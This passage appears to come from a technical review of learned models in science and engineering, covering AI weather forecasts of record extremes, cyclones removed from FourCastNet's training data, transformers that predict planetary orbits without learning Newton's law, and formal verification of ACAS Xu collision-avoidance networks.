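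For wind, three of the learned ensembles were 16–19% better than ECMWF's ensemble at the record threshold two days ahead, while GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Their advantage shrank at larger margins and longer lead times. WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were both about 5% worse than ECMWF's ensemble ten days ahead at a margin of 2, and only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead at every margin and lead time.

### Which data count as the truth

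Scoring a forecast over the whole globe requires a value for every grid cell, so researchers usually treat an analysis as the truth. ERA5 and the operational analyses often disagree about extremes, partly because ERA5 uses an older version of ECMWF's model and larger grid cells. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analyses, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

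In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured the learned models' errors against ERA5 and HRES's errors against the operational analyses. This standard practice is meant to avoid penalising a model for systematic differences between the data sets. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on their coarser grid and scored every model against both data sets. The table gives the root-mean-square errors of two-day forecasts for readings from 2020 that broke a record according to ERA5.

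| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against operational analyses | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against operational analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 K | 0.87 K | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 K | 1.40 K | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 K | 1.42 K | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 K | 1.49 K | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, HRES performs worst of the models when scored against ERA5 and best when scored against the operational analyses. Scoring each model against its own data, as in the April study, would give errors of 0.87 K for HRES and about 1.4 K for the learned models. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather for operational use, scoring every model against the operational analyses, and HRES still performed best. But HRES's forecasts start from those analyses, so this comparison may favour it.

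HRES did better on wind against both ERA5 and the operational analyses, which makes wind the strongest remaining evidence for the April finding. Exaggeration might explain the result against ERA5, because HRES predicted 4,438 wind records and ERA5 contained only 2,676. It doesn't explain the result against the operational analyses, which contained 5,096. However, the advantage depends on choosing cases by their outcome. When Van Velthoven and colleagues instead chose cases where HRES and a learned model had both forecast a wind record, the learned model had the smaller error against ERA5.

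Weather stations provide a more independent check, although both ERA5 and the operational analyses use their readings. Wessel and colleagues found that the ensembles' scores were much closer when judged against ERA5, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for heat records at some lead times. They then used 5,778 stations, each with its own records. WeatherNext 2's Brier score was better than that of ECMWF's ensemble by 10% at a lead time of three days and by 19% at three and a half days, when it is daytime over most land. But 50–52% of station records were hotter than any member of the learned ensembles had forecast, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's.

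### How the choice of score reverses the ranking

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, kept the forecasts, records and reference data the same and changed only the score. Zhang, who led the April study, is a co-author. They compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora in 2022. All four were deterministic, and they made different kinds of mistakes. For heat records, combining lead times from one to ten days, the results were:

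| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

HRES generally scores better than the learned models for heat, cold and wind when only record-breaking days are counted, because this leaves out its many false alarms. Biegert and colleagues also used a weighted squared error that includes false alarms. On that score, HRES was considerably worse than all three learned models at longer lead times.

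The second score is also skewed, in its case towards cautious forecasts. If the record is 40 °C, a forecast of 38 °C on a day that reaches 42 °C receives a penalty of 4 points, while a forecast of 42 °C on a day that reaches 38 °C receives 12. The false alarm is therefore penalised three times as heavily as the equally large miss. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsuitable where missing a dangerous event is worse than a false alarm.

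Biegert and colleagues then separated how much information the forecasts contained from how well their values were calibrated. All four models contained roughly the same amount of information about records, with Pangu-Weather slightly behind. Most of the difference in scores came from calibration, which a user can partly correct. They conclude that HRES appears better on records only under the score that ignores false alarms. In the April study, HRES also did better on measures that count false alarms, but those comparisons scored each model against its own data.

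The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on what each one costs. If a heat warning costs a city €1 million and prevents €10 million of harm when the heat arrives, the city should issue it whenever the probability is above 10%. The city can't make that choice from a deterministic forecast, which gives no probability. This is a practical reason to prefer ensembles, whether learned or physics-based.

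### Local records and unseen storms

There is good evidence that the best learned ensembles outperformed ECMWF's on record heat in 2022. But all three October papers take their main results from that year, so they share the same heatwaves and do not confirm the result independently. ECMWF has also increased its ensemble's resolution since then.

A local record may not be new to a learned model. The first 40 °C day in the United Kingdom, in July 2022, was far outside British experience, but such temperatures are common in hotter countries that ERA5 also covers. A network trained on the whole globe may be able to apply what it learned from those countries to the United Kingdom. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that the atmosphere can also be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record.

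Sun and colleagues tested global novelty by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, a learned model. They deleted every moment between 1979 and 2015 when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data, including cyclones of roughly Category 3 and above on the five-category scale. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones. They trained each version five times from different random starting parameters and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

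The control version predicted the storms' strengthening about as well as the version trained on all the data, though both predicted storms that were somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones predicted slower strengthening once the pressure approached 988 hPa, and its forecasts barely went below 980 hPa, whereas the real storms fell below 970 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken.

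Selection by outcome does not explain this failure, because all the versions were tested on the same storms. The smaller amount of data does not explain it either, because the control had no more. The experiment is clear evidence that this model fails to extrapolate for this kind of weather. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to fail in the same way because those models are trained similarly, but the team tested only one model, which was deterministic.

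Two further versions of FourCastNet were trained with strong cyclones removed from only one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. When tested on storms in that ocean, both versions predicted strengthening, and for many storms the predicted pressure fell well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong cyclones from that ocean did about as well as the version trained on all the data. FourCastNet could therefore use strong cyclones from one ocean to predict those in another.

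It could not do the same with storms outside the tropics. The training data still contained many of these with pressures below 988 hPa, but they get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour. The two kinds of storm also differ in how wind relates to pressure. The model's performance seems to depend on whether it trained on storms that work in a similar way, which a list of local records can't show.

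Two other papers from October 2026 report better results for learned models, but neither repeats this test. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones. Two operational models beat ECMWF's ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. Strong cyclones were not removed from their training data, so the result doesn't show how they would perform on an unprecedented one. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a model that generates synthetic rainstorms to supplement short records. Trained without the most extreme storms, it still generated many in the excluded range. Generating plausible extreme storms is a different task from predicting when one will occur, but the result is evidence against a general rule that learned models can't go beyond their training data.

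### A good score without a known reason

In a strong cyclone, the inward push from the pressure difference nearly balances the outward effects of the circling wind. For air above the layer that friction with the surface slows, the balance is

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind speed around it and g the acceleration due to gravity. The term fV accounts for the Earth's rotation. Sun and colleagues found that the cyclones in ERA5 satisfy this equation, but that FourCastNet's cyclones do not within about 200 km of the centre, even when the model was trained on all the data.

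The fully trained version still predicted the storms' strengthening fairly well, so its success did not depend on reproducing this balance. The version trained without strong cyclones was not noticeably worse at reproducing the balance, so enforcing it might not have helped that version. Nobody has identified what the fully trained version relied on instead, so it is hard to say for which storms it would fail.

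Average scores would not have revealed the problem, because the version that failed scored about the same as the others on ordinary weather and weak cyclones, much like the interchangeable predictors that D'Amour and colleagues described. Its forecasts showed a moderate storm when a devastating one was coming, and nothing in them indicated an error.

There is reason to expect a physics-based model to work beyond a record, because its equations do not change there. Yet ECMWF's ensemble was inaccurate for London in July 2022. The temperature near the ground depends heavily on processes that the model simplifies, such as turbulence in the lowest air, and the laws of motion do not guarantee that those simplifications hold. There can therefore be good reason to trust a model's general behaviour even when it makes large errors in the quantity people care about.

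Zhang and colleagues recommend running both kinds of model in parallel. Like Sun and colleagues, they also suggest simulating extremes that have not yet happened with physics-based models and adding the results to the training data of learned models. Such simulations can supply physically plausible cyclones stronger than any on record. Sun and colleagues caution that researchers still have to work out how to place these storms in realistic global weather without causing unphysical forecasts.

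## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law of gravity

It is easier to study what a learned model relies on with planetary orbits than with cyclones. Orbits follow one short equation, so researchers can simulate as many as they like and compare what a model has learned with the known answer.

Johannes Kepler described the shapes and timing of the planets' orbits in the early 1600s without knowing what caused them. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, published in 1687, gives the force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r as

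F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this equation produces Kepler's orbits, and it also applies to moons, falling objects and spacecraft. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also picks up the law behind them.

### Ten million simulated solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass. They recorded the planets' positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, a symbol like the ones language models use for words or parts of words.

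They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the next token. Its R² was above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. Compared with assuming that the planet stays still, the network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

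The bins are too coarse for navigating a spacecraft. The coordinates run from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the average distance from the Earth to the sun), so each bin is 0.014 AU wide, more than five times the distance to the Moon. But the predictions were accurate enough for the experiment's purpose, which was to test what the network had learned.

### The inductive bias probe

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on a small data set. Many different answers can fit a small data set, and the ones the network learns show its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues used this idea to build a test they call an inductive bias probe.

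In the simplest version, a walker starts at position 1 in a row of five positions, and the network receives only the list of moves. The lists "right, right" and "right, right, left, right" both end at position 3. After training a network on many such lists, the researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled lists. If the network tracks the position, it should give the same label to any two lists that end at position 3. Over 100 random labellings, it should also often give different labels to lists that end at different positions.

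On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. An older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both predicted legal moves every time.

For orbits, the position on the row becomes the physical state: the masses, relative position and relative velocity of a planet and its star, which together take six numbers. The probe has four steps:

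1. Make up a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a weighted sum of the six numbers, and calculate it for 100 orbits.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the transformer to predict that quantity from the recorded positions.
3. Repeat this with new weights until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Give every copy the same new orbits, and check whether orbits in similar states get similar predictions and orbits in different states get different ones.

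A reference model that receives the true state does the same tasks, and its predictions show how similar the transformer's predictions for each pair of orbits should be. The transformer matched the reference poorly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Force predictions and symbolic regression

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on the eight planets of our solar system, supplying the correct force at 1% of the points. They scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. For a nearly circular orbit like the Earth's, the correct force vector has almost constant length and points at the sun, but the transformer's predicted vectors were poor.

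The reference model performed well, but it had no built-in physics either. It averaged the forces at the two labelled points whose true states were closest to that of the new point. Its only advantage was starting from the right variables.

For a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer on the size of the force in thousands of solar systems and looked for a formula that described its predictions. Symbolic regression is a search for such formulas. A program combines variables, constants and operations into candidate equations, keeps changing the promising ones, and favours those that fit well and are short. Here it could use the true masses and distance. It ran five times, each time on a different random sample of 1,000 predictions:

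| Sample | Formula for the transformer's force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas leave out distance, and none contains both masses. The same procedure found Newton's law in all five samples when applied to the reference model.

Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, but this doesn't mean that it contains five laws. When no short formula fits a set of predictions, the search returns a poor one, which can vary with the sample. Still, the search found no simple law that fit the predictions.

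A smaller test used o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each received 450 positions from an orbit and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other points were poor. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

### Prediction without forces

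In the main simulation, the star barely moves and the planets do not affect each other. A planet's own mass therefore has almost no influence on the positions given to the network. Doubling the mass would double both the force on the planet and its resistance to acceleration, so its orbit would stay the same. No network could work out the planet's mass, and therefore the force, from such data alone.

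The experiments partly deal with this problem. In the test on the size of the force, the training data included two correct values from each test solar system. One value is enough to work out the product of the two masses, after which the force depends only on distance. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, so that both bodies visibly move. It did no better on the probe, and symbolic regression returned a force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

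However, a network does not need the law of gravitation to predict these orbits. An undisturbed planet follows an ellipse with the star at one focus:

r = p / (1 + e cos(θ − θ₀))

Here θ is the planet's direction from the star. The constants p, e and θ₀ set the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse, and three observed positions are enough to find them. Kepler also discovered that the line from the star to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which lets us calculate when the planet reaches each point. This method uses no masses or forces, and for a single undisturbed planet it gives the same predictions as Newton's law. Training a network to predict positions therefore doesn't favor Newton's law over this method, which is a case of underspecification.

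### Three changes to the transformer

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the transformer failed to learn Newton's law and whether simple changes would fix it. They added three inductive biases.

The first was spatial smoothness. When each bin has its own token, the network starts with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa's team had released and tried to read coordinates from its tokens with a linear probe, which looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal values that tracks some quantity. The R² was only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud that kept the rough layout but lost the detail. They think a network without a good map of space can't calculate distances reliably, let alone forces. They acknowledge that the network could store a better map in a form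 that a linear probe misses. Its accurate predictions suggest that it had some way of relating the bins.

In experiments with sine waves, fewer bins gave better maps. Using ten times as many bins would require about 14 times as much data for a map of the same quality, according to the formula that Liu and colleagues fitted. A simpler solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

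That makes the predictions unstable, because each one becomes an input to the next and small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this because every prediction has to land in one of them. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried. Without noise, bins could still do better when there was a lot of data, which may explain why Vafa's team found that bins worked better.

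Even with both changes, the transformer did not become Newtonian. The third change was temporal locality, which meant limiting how many past positions the network could use. Newton's laws need only two. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Liu and colleagues trained networks that could use different numbers of past positions, then probed their internal values. With two past positions, the probe recovered the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.999 and the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. With 100 past positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The difference is larger than it looks, because an R² of 0.9 leaves an error about a third as large as the spread of the quantity itself, while 0.999 leaves about 3%.

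The network that represented force better made worse predictions. Longer histories gave smaller errors because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise. A developer choosing between these networks by test score would have picked the one that fits ellipses.

Two past positions were enough only because Liu and colleagues gave every simulated star the same mass. Two positions give a planet's velocity, but measuring the pull of a star of unknown mass requires at least a third position. In the simulations by Vafa and colleagues, the heaviest stars pull ten times as hard as the lightest at the same distance, so a network limited to two positions couldn't have predicted the orbits accurately.

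Liu and colleagues suggest that a force-based network would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. A linear probe can show that a network contains a quantity, but not that the network uses it. To show that, researchers have to change the quantity inside the network and check how its predictions change. IAIFI, a US research institute for AI and physics, describes such an experiment on a transformer trained on oscillators. The network represented the matrix exponential, a standard way to calculate how such a system changes over time. When the researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions shifted in the direction the formula implies.

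### A network with the laws of motion built in

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) had already recovered the law of gravitation from data on the real solar system by building more physics into the network. They trained it on 30 years of orbits for 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons) and kept another three years to check the results.

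The researchers used a graph network, which represents each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link. For every link, a small neural network takes the separation of the two bodies and an adjustable number for each body, and returns a vector. The program applies this vector to one body and its opposite to the other, as Newton's third law requires of forces. It then adds up the vectors on each body and divides by that body's number to get its acceleration, as the second law requires. The adjustable numbers therefore act as masses and the vectors as forces. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) had introduced this correspondence.

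The network still had to learn how the force between two bodies depends on their masses and separation. It predicted accelerations well, but its orbits began to drift after several months, and its estimates of the masses were wrong by 9.1% on average. Lemos and colleagues then applied symbolic regression to the small network that calculated the forces. The program tested more than 100 million formulas, and Newton's law had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. When they replaced the neural network with this formula and re-estimated the masses, the average error fell to 1.6%. The orbits were then as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses.

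The largest errors were for bodies that barely affect any others in the data. Venus, for example, has no moon, and its own orbit depends very little on its mass. Tracking a spacecraft as it flew past Venus would improve the mass estimate much more than further decades of observing the planet's orbit, because Venus would bend the spacecraft's path.

This success doesn't show what the transformer lacked, because the two experiments differ in many ways. Lemos and colleagues trained on accelerations rather than position tokens, rotated the data at random so that no direction was special, and gave the network distances on a logarithmic scale. They acknowledge that the method worked only because they built in prior knowledge, including Newton's second and third laws. They argue that the network is reliable only on inputs like its training data, while the formula should work at any scale, even for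 galaxies. But they could be confident in the formula because they already knew the law was right.

When the law is unknown, a short formula that fits the data might still be wrong elsewhere. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes a case with no textbook answer, in which researchers used the same approach on a detailed simulation of dark matter and found a new formula that predicts its concentration from the mass of nearby structures. They would have to test it on new data, like any fitted formula.

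### Othello boards and taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on the moves of the board game Othello. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. But when the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong, yet allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. On the probe, the networks were also more likely to confuse two boards that allowed the same moves. The networks had been trained to predict moves, and many different boards allow the same ones.

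A network can score poorly on the probe and still have learned something useful about the board. On the Othello probe, the transformer trained on games was no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart. But after fine-tuning to predict which player had more tiles, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network trained from scratch. Still, across all the networks, those with better probe scores tended to learn such tasks better.

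Fine-tuning shows how a network adapts to a new task, but it may not reveal all the information the network contains. Vafa et al. (2024) trained a transformer on taxi routes through Manhattan and reconstructed a street map from the routes it generated. The map looked nothing like the real one. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the network. They could identify 99.6% of intersections reliably from its internal values. When they changed the location stored in the network, its next turn usually changed to suit the new location.

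The network took wrong turns because it sometimes failed to track its location, especially on trips much longer than those in its training data. Strengthening its internal signal for the current location raised the share of trips without an impossible turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. Its representations of intersections with the same legal turns were also close together but still distinct, so the grouping found in Othello doesn't rule out an accurate representation of the board. Examining the inside of the orbit transformer might similarly reveal more physics than its force predictions suggest, but an engineer relying on those predictions would still get the wrong forces.

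The map depended heavily on the training data. The taxi network had learned from random walks. In a network of the same size trained on slightly varied shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 17% of intersections. Random walks include many turns that a driver heading straight for a destination would never take. Similarly, deliberate changes to a heating system provide information that its normal logs lack.

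### New masses, a thruster and a third body

An engineer who needs only rough positions of undisturbed planets could use the transformer, but its lack of a force law becomes a problem when the system changes.

With Newton's law, an engineer can change the star's mass by changing one number. The transformer has no input for mass and has to infer the star's pull from earlier positions. The engineer can't specify that the next star has 10 times the sun's mass, which is twice the heaviest in the training data. Even if the engineer supplies several positions from the new system, the transformer's test score doesn't show that it would predict the next ones correctly.

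A thruster adds a term to the equation for a spacecraft:

acceleration = gravity + thrust / mass of the spacecraft

Suppose a spacecraft is following the Earth's orbit when a short burn makes it 1 km/s faster. Newton's law predicts that its next orbit will take 406 days instead of 365 and reach about 15% farther from the sun. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix positions from before and after the burn. A network that uses only the last two positions could predict accurately again once both came after the burn, but it would keep making errors if the thruster stayed on. In the graph network of Lemos and colleagues, an engineer could add the thrust to the other forces, because the designers fixed the step that sums the forces.

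Developers can also train a model with control actions among its inputs, but good control doesn't guarantee good predictions. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) examined three kinds of model that learn how a system responds to actions, using simple simulated systems that included a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. Some controllers did their task well even though their models' predictions were inaccurate a few steps ahead. When the models worked from images of the cart and pole, their predictions departed from the true motion within 0.6 seconds. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that other parts of the controller may compensate for the bad predictions. If so, an engineer couldn't safely use the model alone to predict the effect of a new thruster.

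The simulation left out the gravitational pull between planets. The heaviest planets that Vafa and colleagues simulated had a thousandth of the sun's mass. Such a planet pulls on an object 0.1 AU away with 10% of the force that the sun would exert on it from 1 AU, but in the training data, two planets could pass that close without affecting each other. A network that learned those data perfectly would make the same error, as does the physics-based simulator that produced them.

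The simulator is much easier to correct. Newton's law applies to every pair of masses, so an engineer can add the missing forces without observing any close encounters. Astronomers have also used the law to find an unknown planet. By the 1840s, Uranus was drifting away from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the difference, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position.

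## Neural networks in aircraft: properties stated in physical terms

Engineers can ask much more precise questions about a learned model when its inputs are physical quantities and its training data came from a physical model. Both conditions hold for experimental networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft which way to turn to avoid other aircraft. The networks were trained to reproduce, in less memory, a table of advisories computed from a model of aircraft motion. Their inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write the rule "never ignore an aircraft that is close and coming head-on" as inequalities. A program can then try to prove that a network obeys the rule for every input.

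### Computing the advisory table

ACAS Xu chooses one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) lists seven quantities that determine the choice. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two are the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

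The designers treated an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which the current situation and the chosen advisory determine the probability of each situation a moment later. The motion of the aircraft determines these probabilities. The designers also set costs, with a high cost for a collision and a low one for an alert that disturbs the flight. The expected cost of giving advisory a in situation s is then

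Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that s′ comes next, and taking the minimum means assuming that the system picks the lowest-cost advisory from then on. Dynamic programming solves this equation by working backwards from situations whose outcome is known.

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000, and the chance of one is 0.3% if the aircraft flies on and 0.1% if it turns. Flying on has an expected penalty of 30, and turning has an expected penalty of 10 plus the penalty for the alert. The system turns if the alert penalty is 15 but flies on if it is 25. The motion model predicts the result of each advisory, but people set the penalties and so decide how many unnecessary turns are worth one avoided collision.

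The table stores a score for each of five advisories at 120 million combinations of the seven quantities. That makes 600 million numbers, or more than 2 GB, even though the designers had already shrunk the table by a factor of 180 by removing points where the scores changed smoothly. A modern computer could easily hold 2 GB, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, and to fit on older avionics the table had to be smaller than about 120 MB.

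### Forty-five small networks

Julian and colleagues first tried decision trees, which store the table as a series of yes-or-no questions. Trees of up to 100 MB still changed the best advisory at more than 6% of the table's points. A neural network with about 600,000 parameters changed it at 2% and took up 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size.

The network needed an unusual training objective because the two best advisories often have almost equal scores, and a small error can swap them. When trained with ordinary squared error, the network preserved the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. Increasing the penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or another look better raised this to 90–94%. The scores still had to be fairly accurate because sensors are imperfect, so ACAS Xu averages the scores over several possible situations, weighted by their likelihood,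 before it chooses an advisory.

One large network was too slow, taking 50 times as long as a table lookup. The researchers therefore trained a separate small network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each of the 45 networks takes the other five quantities as inputs and returns five scores. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 units and about 11,000 parameters. Only one network runs for each situation, so the system is slightly faster than the table.

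In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.85 in 10,000 with the first set of small networks, compared with 1.47 in 10,000 with the table. One cause of the difference was a rule that penalised "clear of conflict" if the aircraft had already received a turn advisory and would still pass within 4,000 feet of the intruder on a straight course. The penalty created a sudden jump in the scores, which small networks reproduce badly. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and used a formula for the closest approach to add it back to the network's output. This reduced the probability to 1.56 in 10,000.

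Training the networks to match the final tuned table reduced their collision figure again, to 1.45. This was within about 2% of the table's figure, but the networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

### Proving a property by cases

Simulation checks only the encounters someone runs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove statements about every input in a stated range. They used a version of the 45 networks with six hidden layers of 50 units each (300 per network).

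Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a total, x, and outputs max(0, x). The unit is "on" if x is positive and "off" otherwise, and in either case its output is a linear function of its inputs. Once it is fixed which units are on and which are off, the whole network is a linear formula.

Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 4, and two units, u and v:

u = max(0, x − 1)

v = max(0, x − 3)

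y = u − 2v

Suppose the output y must stay below 2.5. Tests at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 give outputs of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 1, which are all acceptable but leave the values in between unchecked. Looking at the units separately doesn't settle the question either, because u can reach 3 while v can be as low as 0, which seems to allow y = 3. A proof instead looks for a violation in each combination of cases:

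| u | v | Possible x | Output y | Needed for y ≥ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 to 1 | 0 | impossible |
| on | off | 1 to 3 | x − 1 | x ≥ 3.5 |
| on | on | 3 to 4 | 5 − x | x ≤ 2.5 |
| off | on | none | – | – |

The needed value of x falls outside the possible range in every row, so y stays below 2.5 for every x from 0 to 4. If the limit were 1.5, the second row would need x ≥ 2.5, which is possible. The search would then return a counterexample, such as x = 2.8, where y is 1.8.

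Each of the 300 units has two cases, giving 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one at a time. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding values that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. During the search, it lets a unit's output temporarily differ from max(0, x) and then repairs the mismatch. It splits a unit into its two cases only after five repairs.

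It also uses earlier results to rule out cases. In the example, v can be on only if x is at least 3, and then u must be on too, so the last row needs no separate check. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units often settled all the others. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every network.

### A head-on encounter

One property that they checked concerns an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In numbers, its conditions are:

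- The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet (457 to 549 m) away.
- It is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, which is within 2.4 degrees of directly opposite.
- The aircraft is flying at 980 ft/s or more, and the intruder at 960 ft/s or more.

Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must never have the best score. The property applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The other three cover encounters in which vertical separation will last at least another minute and there was no previous turn advisory. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks in just under eight hours, or about 11 minutes per network.

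This check is useful because a network that reported no conflict here would be badly wrong. But it is little evidence of whether the system prevents collisions. The aircraft are closing at 1,940 ft/s or more, so at the same altitude they would meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 22 feet (7 m) sideways.

The results for six of the ten properties show how much the outcome and the run time varied:

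| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, head-on intruder: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| Close, slower intruder ahead, flying away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| Distant, slow intruder: cost of "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" never the worst choice | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
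| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: only "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

Katz and colleagues report that the 35 violations were later judged acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory. That may be reasonable, but it means the requirement changed after the networks failed it. The violation in the last row was a real error, since the network's output did not match the table it was meant to copy. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy there, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

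Verification programs have improved enough that these networks are now a routine test for them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an ACAS Xu benchmark with 186 checks, each limited to 116 seconds. The checks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

### Collisions under ideal conditions

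A property of a single advisory can't show that two aircraft will stay apart, because separation depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft respond. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) combined the networks with equations of motion. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that turned exactly as advised without delay.

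Their method rounds the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before the network receives them. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can run the network on each input it needs. The program starts from every possible near mid-air collision and works backwards one second at a time. If it reaches an encounter that began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a way for the system to fail. The researchers then replay that encounter without rounding.

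They usually found a failure in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder approaching from behind, but the system turned the aircraft back into danger. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured direction to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These two angles are the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of a scale. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause of the collision.

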